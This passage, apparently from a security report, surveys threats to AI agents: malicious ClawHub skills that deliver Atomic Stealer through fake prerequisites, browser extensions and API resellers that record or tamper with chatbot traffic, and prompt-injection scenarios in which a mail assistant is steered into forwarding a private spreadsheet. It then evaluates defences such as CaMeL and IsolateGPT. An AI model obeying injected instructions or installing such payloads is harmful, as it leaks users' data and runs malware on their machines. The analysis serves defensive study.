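Packages on npm can execute code with full access, as Liu, Wang and colleagues note, so Snyk is wrong about npm when it says that traditional packages, unlike skills, run "in isolated contexts". Skills are more dangerous mainly because the agent acts on their text by itself, often after the user has approved the skill only once. Liu, Wang and colleagues call the mismatch between what a user approves and what a skill does the "consent gap". They cite a December 2025 demonstration in which researchers at Cato CTRL built a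 GIF-making skill that downloaded and ran ransomware. Once the user had approved the skill, it could read and write files and open network connections without asking again.

### The ClawHavoc campaign

ClawHub is the registry for OpenClaw skills. In early February 2026, publishing there required only a SKILL.md file and a GitHub account at least a week old, according to Snyk. ClawHub didn't review skills or require publishers to sign them.

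Secure Blink reports that attackers uploaded at least 14 malicious skills between 27 and 29 January, and that the total across ClawHub and GitHub had passed 230 by 1 February. Antiy's *ClawHavoc* dates Koi's discovery of the campaign to 1 February. According to SC Media, Koi researcher Oren Yomtov and his OpenClaw assistant, Alex, audited all 2,857 skills then on ClawHub. They found 341 malicious skills and attributed 335 to one campaign, which Koi named ClawHavoc.

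The skills were named like ordinary tools, such as a cryptocurrency wallet tracker and a YouTube video summariser. Their instructions claimed that the user had to install another program first. That program was Atomic Stealer, malware that steals data from Apple computers, according to The Hacker News (2026).

With this trick, the skill's folder doesn't need to contain malware, only directions that the user or the agent can follow to get it. Snyk also found skills that pointed to password-protected archives and gave the password in the instructions. Automated virus scanners can't look inside these archives, but an agent can open them with the password.

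*MalSkillBench* (2026) found a fake prerequisite in 607 of 703 malicious skills collected from public ClawHub repositories. It concludes that most of these skills adapt familiar software supply-chain attacks. Other collections are similar. Of the 82 hidden malicious skills examined in *Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention* (2026), 34 were malicious installers, and the other common aim was stealing credentials.

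OpenClaw's creator responded to the February reports by letting users flag suspicious skills, but at least eight of the skills Snyk had confirmed as malicious were still available when it published its audit on 5 February. According to *SKILLLITE* (2026), in March Cisco attributed more than 800 malicious skills, roughly 20% of the registry, to ClawHavoc.

### Why the percentages range from 0.16% to 37%

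Several teams tried to measure the problem, with very different results.

| Study | Skills examined | Method | Flagged | Judged malicious |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu, Wang and colleagues | 31,132 from skills.rest and skillsmp.com, December 2025 | Pattern matching and LLMs | 26.1% | Not attempted |
| Liu, Chen and colleagues | 98,380 from the same two registries, January 2026 | Pattern matching and an LLM, then test runs and manual review | 4.4% | 157 (0.16%) |
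| Snyk | 3,984 from ClawHub and skills.sh, February 2026 | LLMs and fixed rules, then manual review | 36.8%, or 13.4% for critical problems | 76 (1.9%) |
| Koi, as reported by The Hacker News | All 2,857 on ClawHub, February 2026 | Audit by a researcher and an AI agent | Not given | 341 (11.9%) |

The 26.1% figure is the share of skills that contain a vulnerability, which Liu, Wang and colleagues define broadly to include malware, careless code and anything else that could enable harm. A skill can qualify by requesting more access than it needs or by relying on another package without fixing its version. The researchers say their method can't reliably tell malice from negligence. Experts also had trouble, as two who independently labelled 200 skills at first disagreed about 34. Of the skills made for security testing, 67.4% counted as vulnerable, although such tools have to do dangerous things.

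Negligence still matters. An unpinned dependency rates as low severity in this study, but that kind of weakness could let the malicious version of postmark-mcp reach people who had installed a good one.

The study also reports that 5.2% of skills, or about 1,600, had high-severity patterns "strongly suggesting malicious intent". A month later, Liu, Chen and colleagues collected three times as many skills from the same registries and confirmed only 157 as malicious, which makes the 5.2% figure hard to believe.

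Their method was much stricter. After automated analysis flagged 4,287 skills, they ran each one for up to 60 seconds in an isolated container with fake passwords and keys as bait, and recorded what it did. Two researchers then independently reviewed the 762 that did something suspicious. They counted a skill as malicious only if both thought so and the evidence suggested intent.

This procedure misses attacks that take longer to start or wait for a particular event. The researchers checked 413 of the flagged skills they hadn't confirmed and found that 1.9% were attacks the test had missed. At that rate, the unconfirmed skills would include about 80 more attacks, raising the malicious share from 0.16% to 0.24%. Another 93.2% of the sample contained triggers that hadn't gone off during the test. If all such skills were malicious, the share would be about 4%. That is probably far too high,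 since plenty of legitimate code runs only under certain conditions, but the study didn't determine how many of these skills were malicious.

The most misleading published figures are in Snyk's headline, "Prompt Injection in 36%, 1467 Malicious Payloads". In Snyk's own table, 1,467 skills (36.8%) had a security flaw of any kind, and Snyk confirmed 76 as malicious. Its scanner detected prompt injection in 2.6% of ClawHub skills. The post also says that 10.9% of ClawHub skills contain hardcoded secrets such as passwords, but *Exploring the Threat Landscape of Agent Skills*, Snyk's other write-up of the data (by Beurer-Kellner, Kudrinskii and colleagues), gives 0.7%, or 34 skills. The post's February table also lists 10.9% for suspicious downloads, so someone may have copied the number into the wrong row.

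Snyk also reports that its critical-level detectors caught 90 to 100% of the confirmed malicious skills. The true detection rate is probably lower, because the researchers found those skills by manually checking what the scanner had flagged. A malicious skill that the scanner missed had little chance of being included.

The claim that 91% of malicious skills used prompt injection has the same definition problem. In one of the post's examples, Snyk's scanner classifies an obfuscated installation command as prompt injection. Many fake prerequisites could count under that definition. Liu, Chen and colleagues found instructions to override the agent's safety controls or constraints in only 24 (15%) of their 157 malicious skills.

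Koi judged 341 ClawHub skills to be malicious in the same week that Snyk confirmed 76. Snyk's count is probably lower because it manually confirmed only some of the bad skills. Its scanner found suspicious downloads in 10.9% of ClawHub skills, close to Koi's 11.9%. Removals can't explain the difference, because Snyk worked from a historical copy of the registry.

One prolific attacker can also greatly change the percentage of skills that are malicious. Without the ClawHavoc skills, Koi's count would have been 6 out of 2,522, or 0.24%. A single publisher was responsible for 85 of the 157 malicious skills that Liu, Chen and colleagues confirmed. Those 85 skills imitated 85 different brands, used the same template and assured users that the skill never transmitted their credentials. The percentage also depends on the registry's size. ClawHub's 800 malicious skills made up about 20% of the registry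 in March, but would have been 1.2% of the 65,175 listings it had by the time *After the Party* (2026) was published in September.

Commercial interests may have encouraged the more alarming presentations. Koi sells a gateway that blocks suspicious packages, and Snyk sells security software and recommends its own free scanner. Both studies led by Liu come mainly from university researchers. The ClawHub campaign was real, however, and Trend Micro, another security company, separately confirmed that skills there were distributing Atomic Stealer, according to Unit 42, the research team of Palo Alto Networks.

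### How well registry scanners work

By September 2026, almost every listing on ClawHub had a verdict from each of three scanners: an LLM, a static analyser that looks for suspicious patterns without running anything, and VirusTotal, which checks files for known malware. The scanners disagreed on 38% of the listings that all three covered (23,702 of 61,990). *After the Party* compared their verdicts with a reference set of 276 cases. Static analysis caught only 22% of the bad skills but rarely flagged a harmless one. The LLM caught 61% and wrongly flagged 19% of the harmless ones. About half of VirusTotal's flags were correct.

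These error rates would make automatic blocking disruptive. If a registry had 10,000 skills, 100 of them malicious, the LLM would catch 61 of the malicious skills but also block about 1,850 harmless ones. The reference cases may have been harder to judge than ordinary listings, in which case the LLM would make fewer mistakes in practice.

Scanner results differ as much elsewhere. *Context Matters* (2026) compared five scanners on 27,111 skills from the registry skills.sh, and only 33 were flagged by all five. *MalSkillBench* tested several scanners on a mixture of real and generated malicious skills. Skill Security Scan caught 8.7% of them. SkillScan-Security caught 84%, but 43% of the skills it flagged were harmless.

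The scanners disagree partly because they look for different things. *ClawHub Security Signals* (2026) found that most skills with a final verdict of malicious had malware in their bundled code. SkillSpector, one of the scanners in that study, looks for risks in what a skill tells an agent to do, and it missed most of these skills. A skill that isn't malicious can still be dangerous because of the access it needs. *Beyond Maliciousness* (2026) argues for measuring malice and access separately, which earlier studies hadn't done across a whole skill registry.

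The registry skills.sh publishes Snyk's verdicts beside its skills, but these warnings can be confusing. For example, a skill for using ClawHub has a medium-risk warning because it downloads other people's skills (skills.sh, 2026). The warning is accurate, but downloading skills is the skill's purpose. Users who see many such warnings will probably learn to ignore them.

Manual review would be more accurate but labor-intensive. Liu, Wang and colleagues' reviewers needed 15 to 30 minutes per skill. Snyk counted more than 500 new skills a day in early February, so reviewing them all would have taken 16 to 31 people working eight hours a day. Liu, Chen and colleagues later counted 12.6 times as many skills as in January.

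A registry can save some of this effort by comparing new skills with existing ones. The 85 brand imitations shared 26 lines, so finding one would have been enough to find the others. Liu, Chen and colleagues also found a near-exact copy of a legitimate presentation skill, with three added lines that made the agent run a script to upload the user's files. A reviewer might miss those lines, but comparing the copy with the original would reveal them immediately.

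Digital signatures would let users check who published a skill and whether anyone had altered it since. According to Snyk, ClawHub had no code signing in early February 2026. Signing wouldn't have stopped the theft through postmark-mcp, because the developer who published the harmless versions also published the malicious one. Verifying his identity wouldn't have stopped it either, since Koi says he used his real name and had a GitHub profile full of legitimate projects. But if npm had let Postmark reserve its own name, users could have seen that the package wasn't official.

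Pinning and review both fail when a skill fetches its instructions from somewhere else. The heartbeat skill for Moltbook, a website for AI agents, downloads a new copy of its instructions every few hours. Whoever runs the website can therefore change the behaviour of every agent that uses the skill without publishing a new version. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues found that 2.9% of ClawHub skills relied on outside content in a similar way. They advise developers to make skills self-contained and leave updates to the registry, so that a scanner can at least examine the text the agent will read.

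Registries act on good evidence. Liu, Chen and colleagues reported 157 malicious skills, and maintainers had removed 147 of them by the time the researchers submitted their paper and removed the other ten later. But removing a listing doesn't delete the skill from computers where people have already installed it.

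## Browser extensions and resellers that record conversations

In July 2025, an update to Urban VPN Proxy, a free browser extension that people install for privacy, began copying users' conversations with chatbots. Koi Security didn't report the extension until December. It had caught the email server postmark-mcp within about a week of the September update that made it malicious.

The extension ran in the browser, where it could read the conversation without having to trick a model. Companies that resell access to a model's API can similarly read everything their customers send and receive, and whatever they record could also help someone train another model.

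### How the extensions collected conversations

Encryption protects a conversation as it travels between the browser and the chatbot's server. But the browser has to decrypt each answer to display it, and an extension with permission to read web pages can read the text there. The Urban VPN Proxy extension added its own script to the pages of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and several other chatbots. The script replaced the browser functions that send and receive the page's data with versions that also copied it. The extension then sent the prompts and answers to Urban VPN's servers, even when the VPN was off. Users could stop this only by uninstalling the extension.

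Koi found the same code in three other products from the publisher, including an ad blocker. The four together had about 6.65 million users on Chrome and 1.38 million on Microsoft Edge. Someone who installed two of them counts twice, and some users may never have opened a chatbot.

The publisher disclosed some of this. Its consent prompt mentioned processing "ChatAI communication", supposedly to protect the user, and its privacy policy said that it collected prompts and answers and disclosed the prompts for "marketing analytics purposes". But its Chrome store page said that it didn't sell users' data to third parties outside approved uses. Malwarebytes' *Chrome extension slurps up AI chats after users installed it for privacy* (2025) describes the collection as technically disclosed but far outside what users expect. That description is generous to the publisher, since anyone who installed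 the extension before the July update never saw the new consent prompt.

The data went to BiScience, a data broker affiliated with the publisher. According to the privacy policy, BiScience turns the raw browsing data into "insights" and shares them with business partners. Koi makes the slightly stronger claim that advertisers bought the conversations. The passages Koi quotes don't show whether the partners received whole conversations or only conclusions drawn from them.

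Google had given Urban VPN Proxy a "Featured" badge, which requires a review by the store's staff. Koi argues that the reviewers either missed the code or saw no problem with it. But they may have reviewed the extension before the code was added in July 2025.

OX Security's *900K Users Compromised* describes a more deceptive pair of extensions, which the company reported to Google on 29 December 2025. They imitated a chat sidebar made by the company AITOPIA, and one had over 600,000 users and the other over 300,000. They read ChatGPT and DeepSeek conversations off the page and, every 30 minutes, sent them to an outside server with the addresses of all open tabs. Such addresses can contain search terms and login tokens.

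The extensions asked users for permission to collect "anonymous, non-identifiable analytics data". In one privacy policy, the developer said it collected no personal information and everything stayed in the browser. In the other, the developer admitted to collecting saved chat history. OX Security couldn't identify the operators, so nobody outside the operation knows who received the conversations. Both extensions have since disappeared from the Chrome store, according to SecurityWeek's *Chrome Extensions With 900,000 Downloads Caught Stealing AI Chats*.

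### What a reseller can read and change

An API router accepts requests for one or more providers at a single address. It works much like the transfer stations that customers use to get round regional bans, although many routers are legitimate businesses. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026) describes the typical design, in which the customer's program logs in to the router instead of the provider. The router therefore has one encrypted connection to the customer and another to the provider, and holds the plain text in between.

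Recording the traffic takes no extra access, because the router must handle the text anyway. The router can also send requests to a cheaper model. Suppose a reseller charges half the official price. It loses money on each request it sends to the advertised model unless it gets a discount at least as large. If it instead uses a model that costs a tenth of the official price, it keeps four-fifths of what the customer paid. The customer sees only text and can't tell whether it came from the right model.

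Changing a tool call is more dangerous. A programming agent runs commands on the developer's machine with the developer's permissions. If the model writes a call to install a software package, the router can substitute a different package before the call reaches the agent. Training the model to resist prompt injection doesn't prevent this, because the model never reads anything from the attacker.

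A provider could sign its answers so that customers can detect such changes. But routers often convert answers from one provider's format to another's, which would break a simple signature. Signing also wouldn't stop a router from recording the conversation.

### Testing what resellers deliver

In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied what they call shadow APIs, services that resell models in restricted regions without documenting where their answers come from. They searched the code published with research papers and found 17 such services used in 187 papers, 116 of which had passed peer review. Of 92 projects that used LLM APIs at two 2024 conferences, 21 included a shadow API's address in their code. The address doesn't prove that the published results came through the service, and readers have no way to find out whether they did.

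Individuals who didn't clearly identify themselves ran 15 of the 17 services, and only one service had a valid company registration in China. Four of the 17 have since closed.

The researchers then tested three of the services, chosen partly for their popularity, on eight models each. They compared the answers with those from the official APIs and used fingerprinting, which sends a model chosen questions and estimates which known model would be most likely to give its answers. Of the 24 endpoints, 11 failed the fingerprint test and another three gave answers that differed substantially from the official model's. The other ten passed, but a service can change the model behind an endpoint at any time.

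One of the largest gaps in quality was on MedQA, a set of multiple-choice medical questions, where Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 83.82% through Google's API and about 37% through each of the three resellers. A cheaper model could explain the gap, as could a technical fault that cut off or garbled the answers, and 11 of the 17 services run on the same open-source reselling software or versions of it. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues treat a poor score only as evidence of inconsistency, and claim substitution only where the fingerprint matches a different specific model. They don't claim to know what the operators intended, and they don't extend the results to the 14 services they didn't test.

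Some resellers' endpoints produced answers that scored nearly twice as harmful as the official model's, while others scored lower. A published jailbreak success rate measured through such a service might therefore describe a different model from the one named in the paper.

In *Your Agent Is Mine*, Liu, Shou and colleagues (2026) looked for active attacks. *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?* (2026), a later study of the same risk, reports that they found malicious routers in real use that can manipulate tool calls or steal secrets. Such a search probably misses some malicious routers, since one that attacks only selected customers could easily pass a test.

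### Who buys recorded conversations

*US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (Tom's Hardware, 2026), drawing on Bloomberg's reporting, says that foreign developers have been buying logs of other people's conversations with American models. *Inside the Gray Market for LLM Access* says that proxy server operators record their users' requests and sell the logs. Neither names a seller, a buyer or a model trained on the material.

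The trade is plausible because the recordings would be useful for training models. If only one in ten of the eight million users of Urban VPN's products had held a single conversation, the collection would contain 800,000 conversations, about as many as the examples DeepSeek used to train its R1 student models. Most would be poor training material, since people ask chatbots about recipes and holidays and nobody has checked the answers. Logs from a router that serves programming agents would be worth more. An agent's software usually sends the whole conversation with every request, so the router receives each tool call and its result, which is the data someone copying an agent wants. The buyer would still have to trust the reseller about which model produced the answers, because the logs of a reseller that substitutes cheaper models will contain those models' answers.

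No public evidence appears to show that a particular model was trained on data from any named extension or independent router. The documented use of Urban VPN's data is marketing. The people behind the AITOPIA imitations are unknown, and the two router studies measured what the services returned or tampered with, not what they stored or sold.

In the closest documented case, AI developers allegedly acted as the middlemen themselves. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), its September threat report, covers distillation among other abuses. According to Channel 24's *Афера десятилетия*, Anthropic says that Moonshot secretly forwarded its own customers' requests to Claude Opus through 5,380 fake accounts and through servers in Singapore and Japan, so customers who thought they were using Kimi received Claude's answers. Anthropic counted almost 300,000 customer sessions in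 ten days in July 2026 and more than 23 million requests between May and July. It says DeepSeek did something similar, with over 12.1 million requests in two weeks.

If this is right, Moonshot ended up with millions of real questions paired with Claude's answers, the kind of data used for distillation. Moonshot may not have trained Kimi on them, since a company could also forward requests to give its customers better answers than its own model can. Tom's Hardware mentions another use described in the same report, in which developers took their own users' prompts and compared the users' answers with Claude's. As with the campaigns Anthropic described in February, the evidence comes from a competitor that could see the requests but not the training.

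The customers had sent passwords, source code and financial reports to what they believed was a Chinese service, but the data reached an American company. Anthropic says the material included working credentials for a Russian defence ministry database, and footage from hundreds of cameras in Chengdu that someone linked to the Chinese army had uploaded.

### The House committees' finding on training data

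The November joint report by the House Homeland Security Committee and the House China committee says that American firms are "helping supply the data that trains PRC models". Yeni Şafak reports that the concern is about data-labelling companies, which pay people to write, sort and grade training material, so the phrase does not seem to mean that American companies sell recordings of conversations. The report's foreword names three companies as having supplied documents or briefings: Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, the maker of Cursor. All three use Chinese models, and none is a data-labelling company.

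Other reporting supports the finding. ChinaTalk's *Piggybacking to the Frontier* identifies at least nine American companies that help Chinese developers in this way, and says that vendors including Mercor, Surge AI, AfterQuery and Turing sell these developers roughly half a billion dollars' worth of data. Forbes BiH's *Isti dobavljači rade za OpenAI i Kinu*, which recounts a Forbes investigation, puts sales to the six largest Chinese AI developers at about $500 million a year. It names Tencent, Alibaba, Ant Group and ByteDance among the customers. Forbes got its estimate from people in the industry, and the two figures may not be independent.

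These vendors also sell reinforcement learning environments. One might contain a working imitation of PowerPoint and a set of rules, written by professional designers, for scoring the slides a model makes with it. The model practises there and learns from its scores. It doesn't need answers from Claude or GPT, so ChinaTalk rightly distinguishes this training from distillation. The sales appear to face no serious legal obstacle, unlike exports of advanced chips.

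This trade weakens one of CNAS's arguments for the importance of distillation, which is that Chinese developers take from Claude what they can't buy from specialist suppliers at home. At least the large Chinese developers can buy it from American suppliers.

### When the customer is genuine

To detect model theft, providers look for false identities, coordinated accounts and prompts that try to extract reasoning. A programmer who pays for Claude with her own card and asks about her own code shows none of these signs, even if a browser extension copies the conversation, because she is doing nothing wrong and the copying happens on her computer. Banning the buyer of the recording from the provider's service would not prevent the sale.

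Traffic through a router is hard to trace because aggregators automatically scramble the information about who sent what, according to AFCEA's *CISA Warns AI Companies of Malicious Knowledge Distillation Campaigns*. Under one of Anthropic's new restrictions, only the account or organisation that created an encrypted block of reasoning can use it. This doesn't exclude a reseller, because the reseller's own account created the block. The reseller would still have to keep the earlier conversation unchanged and get past the filters against extraction.

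Users can protect themselves from these extensions fairly easily by removing any that read every website without needing to, or by using chatbots in a separate browser profile with no extensions installed. A company can allow only approved extensions on its computers, but it has to check them again after updates, since a check in June 2025 would have found nothing wrong with Urban VPN Proxy.

The safest way to get API access is to buy it from the provider or from a reseller that documents where it sends requests. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues also look for an identifiable company, a privacy policy and proper invoices. These details make a reseller accountable but don't prove that it keeps no logs. A company that needs a router to switch between models can run one on its own servers with its own provider accounts, so that no additional third party handles the text.

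*The Proxy Knows Too Much* proposes running routers inside trusted execution environments, which are protected areas of a processor that even the machine's operator can't read. The hardware provides a signed statement of which program is running there, which the customer can check before sending anything. This would let an honest reseller prove that it isn't recording conversations, though a dishonest one has no reason to adopt it.

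Customers can also test a reseller by sending the same questions to it and to the official API, then comparing the answers. They should repeat the test without warning and make the questions look like their normal work. Otherwise a dishonest reseller could recognise the test, send those questions to the genuine model, and use a cheaper one for everything else.

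## Limiting what an extension can make a model do

Suppose the mailbox assistant from earlier, which an email could trick into sending out private mail, also has calendar and web tools. Every morning its user asks it to summarise new mail and add any meetings to the calendar. A stranger then sends an email instructing the assistant to find a salary spreadsheet attached to an old email and forward it to an outside address. The theft succeeds only if the assistant reads the message, follows the instruction, opens the spreadsheet and sends it. Developers can try to block any of these steps, but doing so usually makes the assistant less useful.

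Checking the mail extension doesn't help here. It is genuine, so a registry scan would find nothing wrong, and its login is valid because the user approved it.

### Training and filters

The most convenient defence is a model that reads the stranger's instruction and doesn't follow it. Developers train models to do this by exposing them to many attacks. OpenAI has automated this training with GPT-Red, a model that learns to write prompt injections while other models learn to resist them. According to Help Net Security's *GPT-Red beat human red teamers on a prompt injection test* (2026), GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of scenarios against the older GPT-5.1, while the newer GPT-5.6 Sol fails on only 0.05% of GPT-Red's attempts. The real improvement is smaller than the difference between these figures, because the first test hid instructions in outside material, as in the stranger's email, and the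 second used direct injections, which the attacker types to the model.

Training on more attacks doesn't always help, either. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, reports that it left some agents easier to hijack, and warns that a large collection of attacks may contain the same one many times.

A developer can also put a filter in front of the model to delete suspicious instructions from incoming mail. Simpler methods mark outside text as untrusted or repeat the user's request after it. These measures inconvenience the user little, although a filter occasionally removes a legitimate request. But attackers have defeated many published filters by adapting to them, and *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) notes that neither prompt-based defences nor fine-tuning provides a formal guarantee.

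The best recent comparison of models uses a benchmark from the security company Gray Swan. The figures come from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, as quoted in Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026).

| Model | Chance that an attacker succeeds within 15 attempts |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% |
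| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5.9% |
| Muse Spark | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 20.8% |

With a single attempt, the attacker succeeds 0.2% of the time against Opus 5 and 0.5% against Opus 4.8.

The same model can be much easier to hijack in a different setting. VentureBeat's *Anthropic’s browser agent got hijacked 31.5% of the time before safeguards engaged* reports that rate for Opus 4.8 working in a browser, and 0.5% with Anthropic's additional safeguards on. For the older Opus 4.6, VentureBeat reports no successful attacks in 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When the model operated a graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. By the 200th attempt, the rate was 78.6%, or 57.1% with safeguards. These results don't show how often attacks on a mail assistant would succeed.

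Long office tasks may be harder still. PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach* tests models on such tasks, and the company claims to have successfully attacked frontier models from every provider. PromptArmor works in AI security, so it benefits from alarming results.

### Giving each extension its own model

*IsolateGPT* (Wu, Roesner and colleagues, 2024) is designed to contain extensions that may be hostile. It runs each extension in a separate environment, called a spoke, with its own copy of an LLM and its own memory. A central hub receives the user's request, selects the extensions needed and passes each one only the data it requires. Spokes can communicate with each other only by sending requests through the hub in a fixed format. The programs that carry these messages contain no LLM, so prompt injection can't manipulate them.

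Before forwarding a request, the hub compares it with the plan it made from the user's own words. It then asks the user for permission, and adds a warning if the request wasn't in the plan.

In the running example, the stranger's message reaches only the model in the mail spoke, which can't see the calendar or the web. But the spreadsheet is in the mailbox too, and Wu and colleagues exclude attacks that stay inside one extension from their scope, so the mail spoke's model could follow the instruction and open the file. The only barrier left is IsolateGPT's rule that the user must approve irreversible actions such as sending an email. The design protects the spreadsheet better if it is in a cloud drive, because the mail spoke then has to ask the hub for it. Wu and colleagues tested nearly this case with Gmail and Google Drive, and isolation stopped the theft. Without it, the attacker got the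 document and had the model delete the emails that would have revealed the theft.

IsolateGPT and a version without isolation, both using GPT-4, were each tested against 1,598 attacks. Without isolation, 20.2% of the attacks succeeded. With isolation, 7.6% reached a permission dialog, and every dialog carried a warning. A user who always refused would have stopped all the attacks, while one who always agreed might have let through about 120.

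Isolation didn't reduce the number of tasks the system could complete, but it made many of them slower. The delay was under 30% for three-quarters of the queries. The average time rose from 32 to 39 seconds for requests that used one extension, and from 30 to 65 seconds for those that used several. A sample of queries cost 1.85 times as much. The morning summary uses at least two tools, so it would probably be among the slower tasks. Wu and colleagues measured an unoptimised prototype that started every spoke from scratch, so a finished product should be faster.

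### A plan that the message can't change

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, lets the assistant read the stranger's message but keeps the message from influencing what the assistant does next. It builds on an idea of Simon Willison's, the dual LLM pattern, in which one model plans and another reads untrusted text. For the morning summary, it works like this:

1. A privileged model receives the user's request and the tool descriptions, but none of the mail. It writes a short program in a restricted form of Python that fetches the new messages, gets a summary and any meeting times from each, adds the meetings to the calendar and displays the summaries.
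2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and calls the tools.
3. When the program needs to know what a message says, the interpreter gives it to a quarantined model that has no tools. This model returns a value, such as a summary or a date.
4. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks labels attached to the data and either allows the call or refuses it.

The stranger's instruction may well fool the quarantined model, but the model can't send anything, and the program has no step that forwards a file. The attacker can only make the model return something false, such as a misleading summary or the wrong meeting time.

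The labels matter when the user does want to send something. Suppose the user asks the assistant to send Priya the report she requested in her last email. The program now contains a send step, and the quarantined model reads her message to find out which file she wants. If an attacker has inserted text into that message, the model might name the salary spreadsheet instead. *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains that each label records where a value came from and who may read it. The interpreter refuses to send the spreadsheet if Priya isn't one of its permitted readers, but if she is, the wrong file goes out. Somebody therefore has to write these rules and keep the lists of readers accurate.

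CaMeL treats tool descriptions as trusted because the privileged model needs them to write its program. A malicious MCP server could still use its description to influence the plan, and the label checks would then be the only defense. IsolateGPT has a similar gap, since its hub relies on someone having reviewed the extensions' descriptions.

### What CaMeL scores and what it can't do

The usual test for these designs is AgentDojo, a set of 97 ordinary tasks involving office work, banking, Slack and travel, with 35 goals for an attacker who plants instructions in the data. Published accounts agree that CaMeL stops nearly all the attacks, but differ on how well it performs the ordinary tasks. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* describes its task performance as comparable. *SecureClaw* (2026) reports that CaMeL stopped all 629 attacks in its test but completed only 29 of the 97 ordinary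 tasks, while SecureClaw, the paper's own system, completed 59 and let few attacks through. The SecureClaw team had to adapt CaMeL's code to run the comparison and was testing a competitor, so the figure of 29 may be too low.

Other results also show a substantial loss of performance, though a smaller one. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) tried CaMeL with five models on a benchmark of industrial maintenance tasks. With its label checks turned off, CaMeL lowered the success rate by 21.6 percentage points on average, but by only 13.4 points for the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. When Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) ran CaMeL on AgentDojo's banking tasks in *The LLMbda Calculus*, turning the checks on halved the number of tasks it completed. A developer who wants both kinds of protection therefore has to accept two losses, one from planning in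 advance and another from the checks.

Some requests are impossible by design. If the user says "do what my accountant asks in her email", the privileged model can't write a program for it, because the steps are in a message it isn't allowed to see. An ordinary assistant could read the email and carry out the steps, but an attacker could hijack it by putting instructions in an email.

CaMeL also has trouble with data in an unfamiliar format. An ordinary assistant reads a tool's output before choosing how to use it, but CaMeL's program has to process the output before the privileged model has read any. Peters-Gill and colleagues had to add a description of the output format to every tool to get reasonable results. Each tool needs a description only once, but MCP servers from a public registry may not include them.

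AgentDojo's attacks are now too weak to show much about security. GPT-5.5 resisted all 949 attacks without CaMeL in a version that Peters-Gill and colleagues adapted for teams of agents. But attackers in the Gray Swan test beat the same model within 15 attempts about a fifth of the time. CaMeL's perfect score is therefore weak evidence of its security. The better argument for CaMeL is that even a persuasive message can't add a step to the program.

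### Teams of agents and graphical interfaces

This guarantee can fail when one agent hands work to another. Suppose the mail assistant passes its summaries to a separate agent that writes calendar entries and notifies people. The second agent treats whatever it receives as its user's request, so if a summary contains the stranger's instruction, that agent's privileged model receives it as a trusted command. Peters-Gill and colleagues demonstrated this with three agents that each ran CaMeL. The user asked for a summary of job applicants on Slack, and an instruction hidden in the database made the last agent also email the summary to an outsider.

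The proposed fix, multi-CaMeL, gives agents one channel for instructions, which may not contain anything that came from a tool, and another for data, which the receiving agent's privileged model never sees. Across five models, attacks in the adapted AgentDojo succeeded 12.9% of the time with no protection, 0.2% with CaMeL in each agent and never with multi-CaMeL. On the maintenance tasks, CaMeL reduced usefulness by 21.6 points, and multi-CaMeL reduced it by a further 3.2.

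Agents that click through websites and desktop programs are harder to plan for. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) reports that plans for such tasks contained 41 tool calls and 40 branches on average, compared with 5 calls and 4 branches for AgentDojo, because the plan has to allow for every window or error message that might appear. More branches also give an attacker more opportunities, because outside text can't add a step to a CaMeL plan but can influence which of the existing steps run. For example, if the plan says to alert the user's manager about urgent mail, a stranger can trigger the alert by writing an urgent-sounding email.

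*Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (2026) presents COBRA, which checks an agent's web requests and MCP calls as well as its plan. It can't judge the meaning of free text inside a permitted request, or check a value that never appears in one. It also doesn't yet cover programs that communicate in other ways.

Garby and colleagues found a subtler problem in CaMeL's labels. Suppose a program sets a flag to "yes" and changes it to "no" if the user's bank balance is low. If the balance is high, the program skips the change, so CaMeL never marks the flag as secret. A later step that sends an email whenever the flag is "yes" then reveals that the balance is high. An attacker can't write this program through an email, because only the privileged model writes programs, but that model might write one with the same structure by accident.

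Their alternative is a small programming language for agents, with machine-checked proofs that its labels don't leak in this way. An agent written in it resisted all but two of 1,296 attacks on the banking tasks. With its checks always on, it completed about as many tasks as CaMeL did with its checks off. This avoids much of the drop in task completion that label checks cause, at least for banking.

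### Narrow credentials

A developer who doesn't want to rebuild the assistant can give it less access. If its mail token allows reading but not sending, the assistant can open the spreadsheet but can't email it to anyone. The user then has to send every reply. A token that covers only the last day's mail would keep the assistant from opening the old spreadsheet, but also from answering questions about last month's messages.

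The developer has to restrict every way the assistant can send data out. The web tool can put data in a URL it requests, and the calendar tool can put it in an invitation to an outside guest. A read-only mail token is of little use if the assistant can still do either.

Short-lived tokens offer little protection in this example because the theft takes place during the morning summary, while the token is valid. Expiry helps if someone steals the token itself, or if another injection arrives when the assistant has no work to do. Short-lived tokens also require either more frequent logins or a system that issues a new token for each task.

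These limits apply whatever the model decides, but they are coarse. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) notes that a valid credential doesn't by itself establish which actions someone authorised.

### The Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns Willison's three conditions for data theft into a rule for developers. Under this rule, until models can reliably detect injections, an agent may have at most two of three properties in one session: it processes untrusted input, it can reach private data or sensitive systems, or it can change anything or communicate with the outside. If a task needs all three, it requires human supervision or some other reliable check.

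The morning assistant has all three. Meta discusses an almost identical mail assistant and suggests a way to restrict each property.

| What the developer restricts | What the assistant does | Where the theft stops | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrusted input | Reads mail only from trusted senders | It never reads the stranger's message | It misses mail from new contacts |
| Private data | Works in a test account with no real mail | It has no spreadsheet to open | It is useless as a personal assistant |
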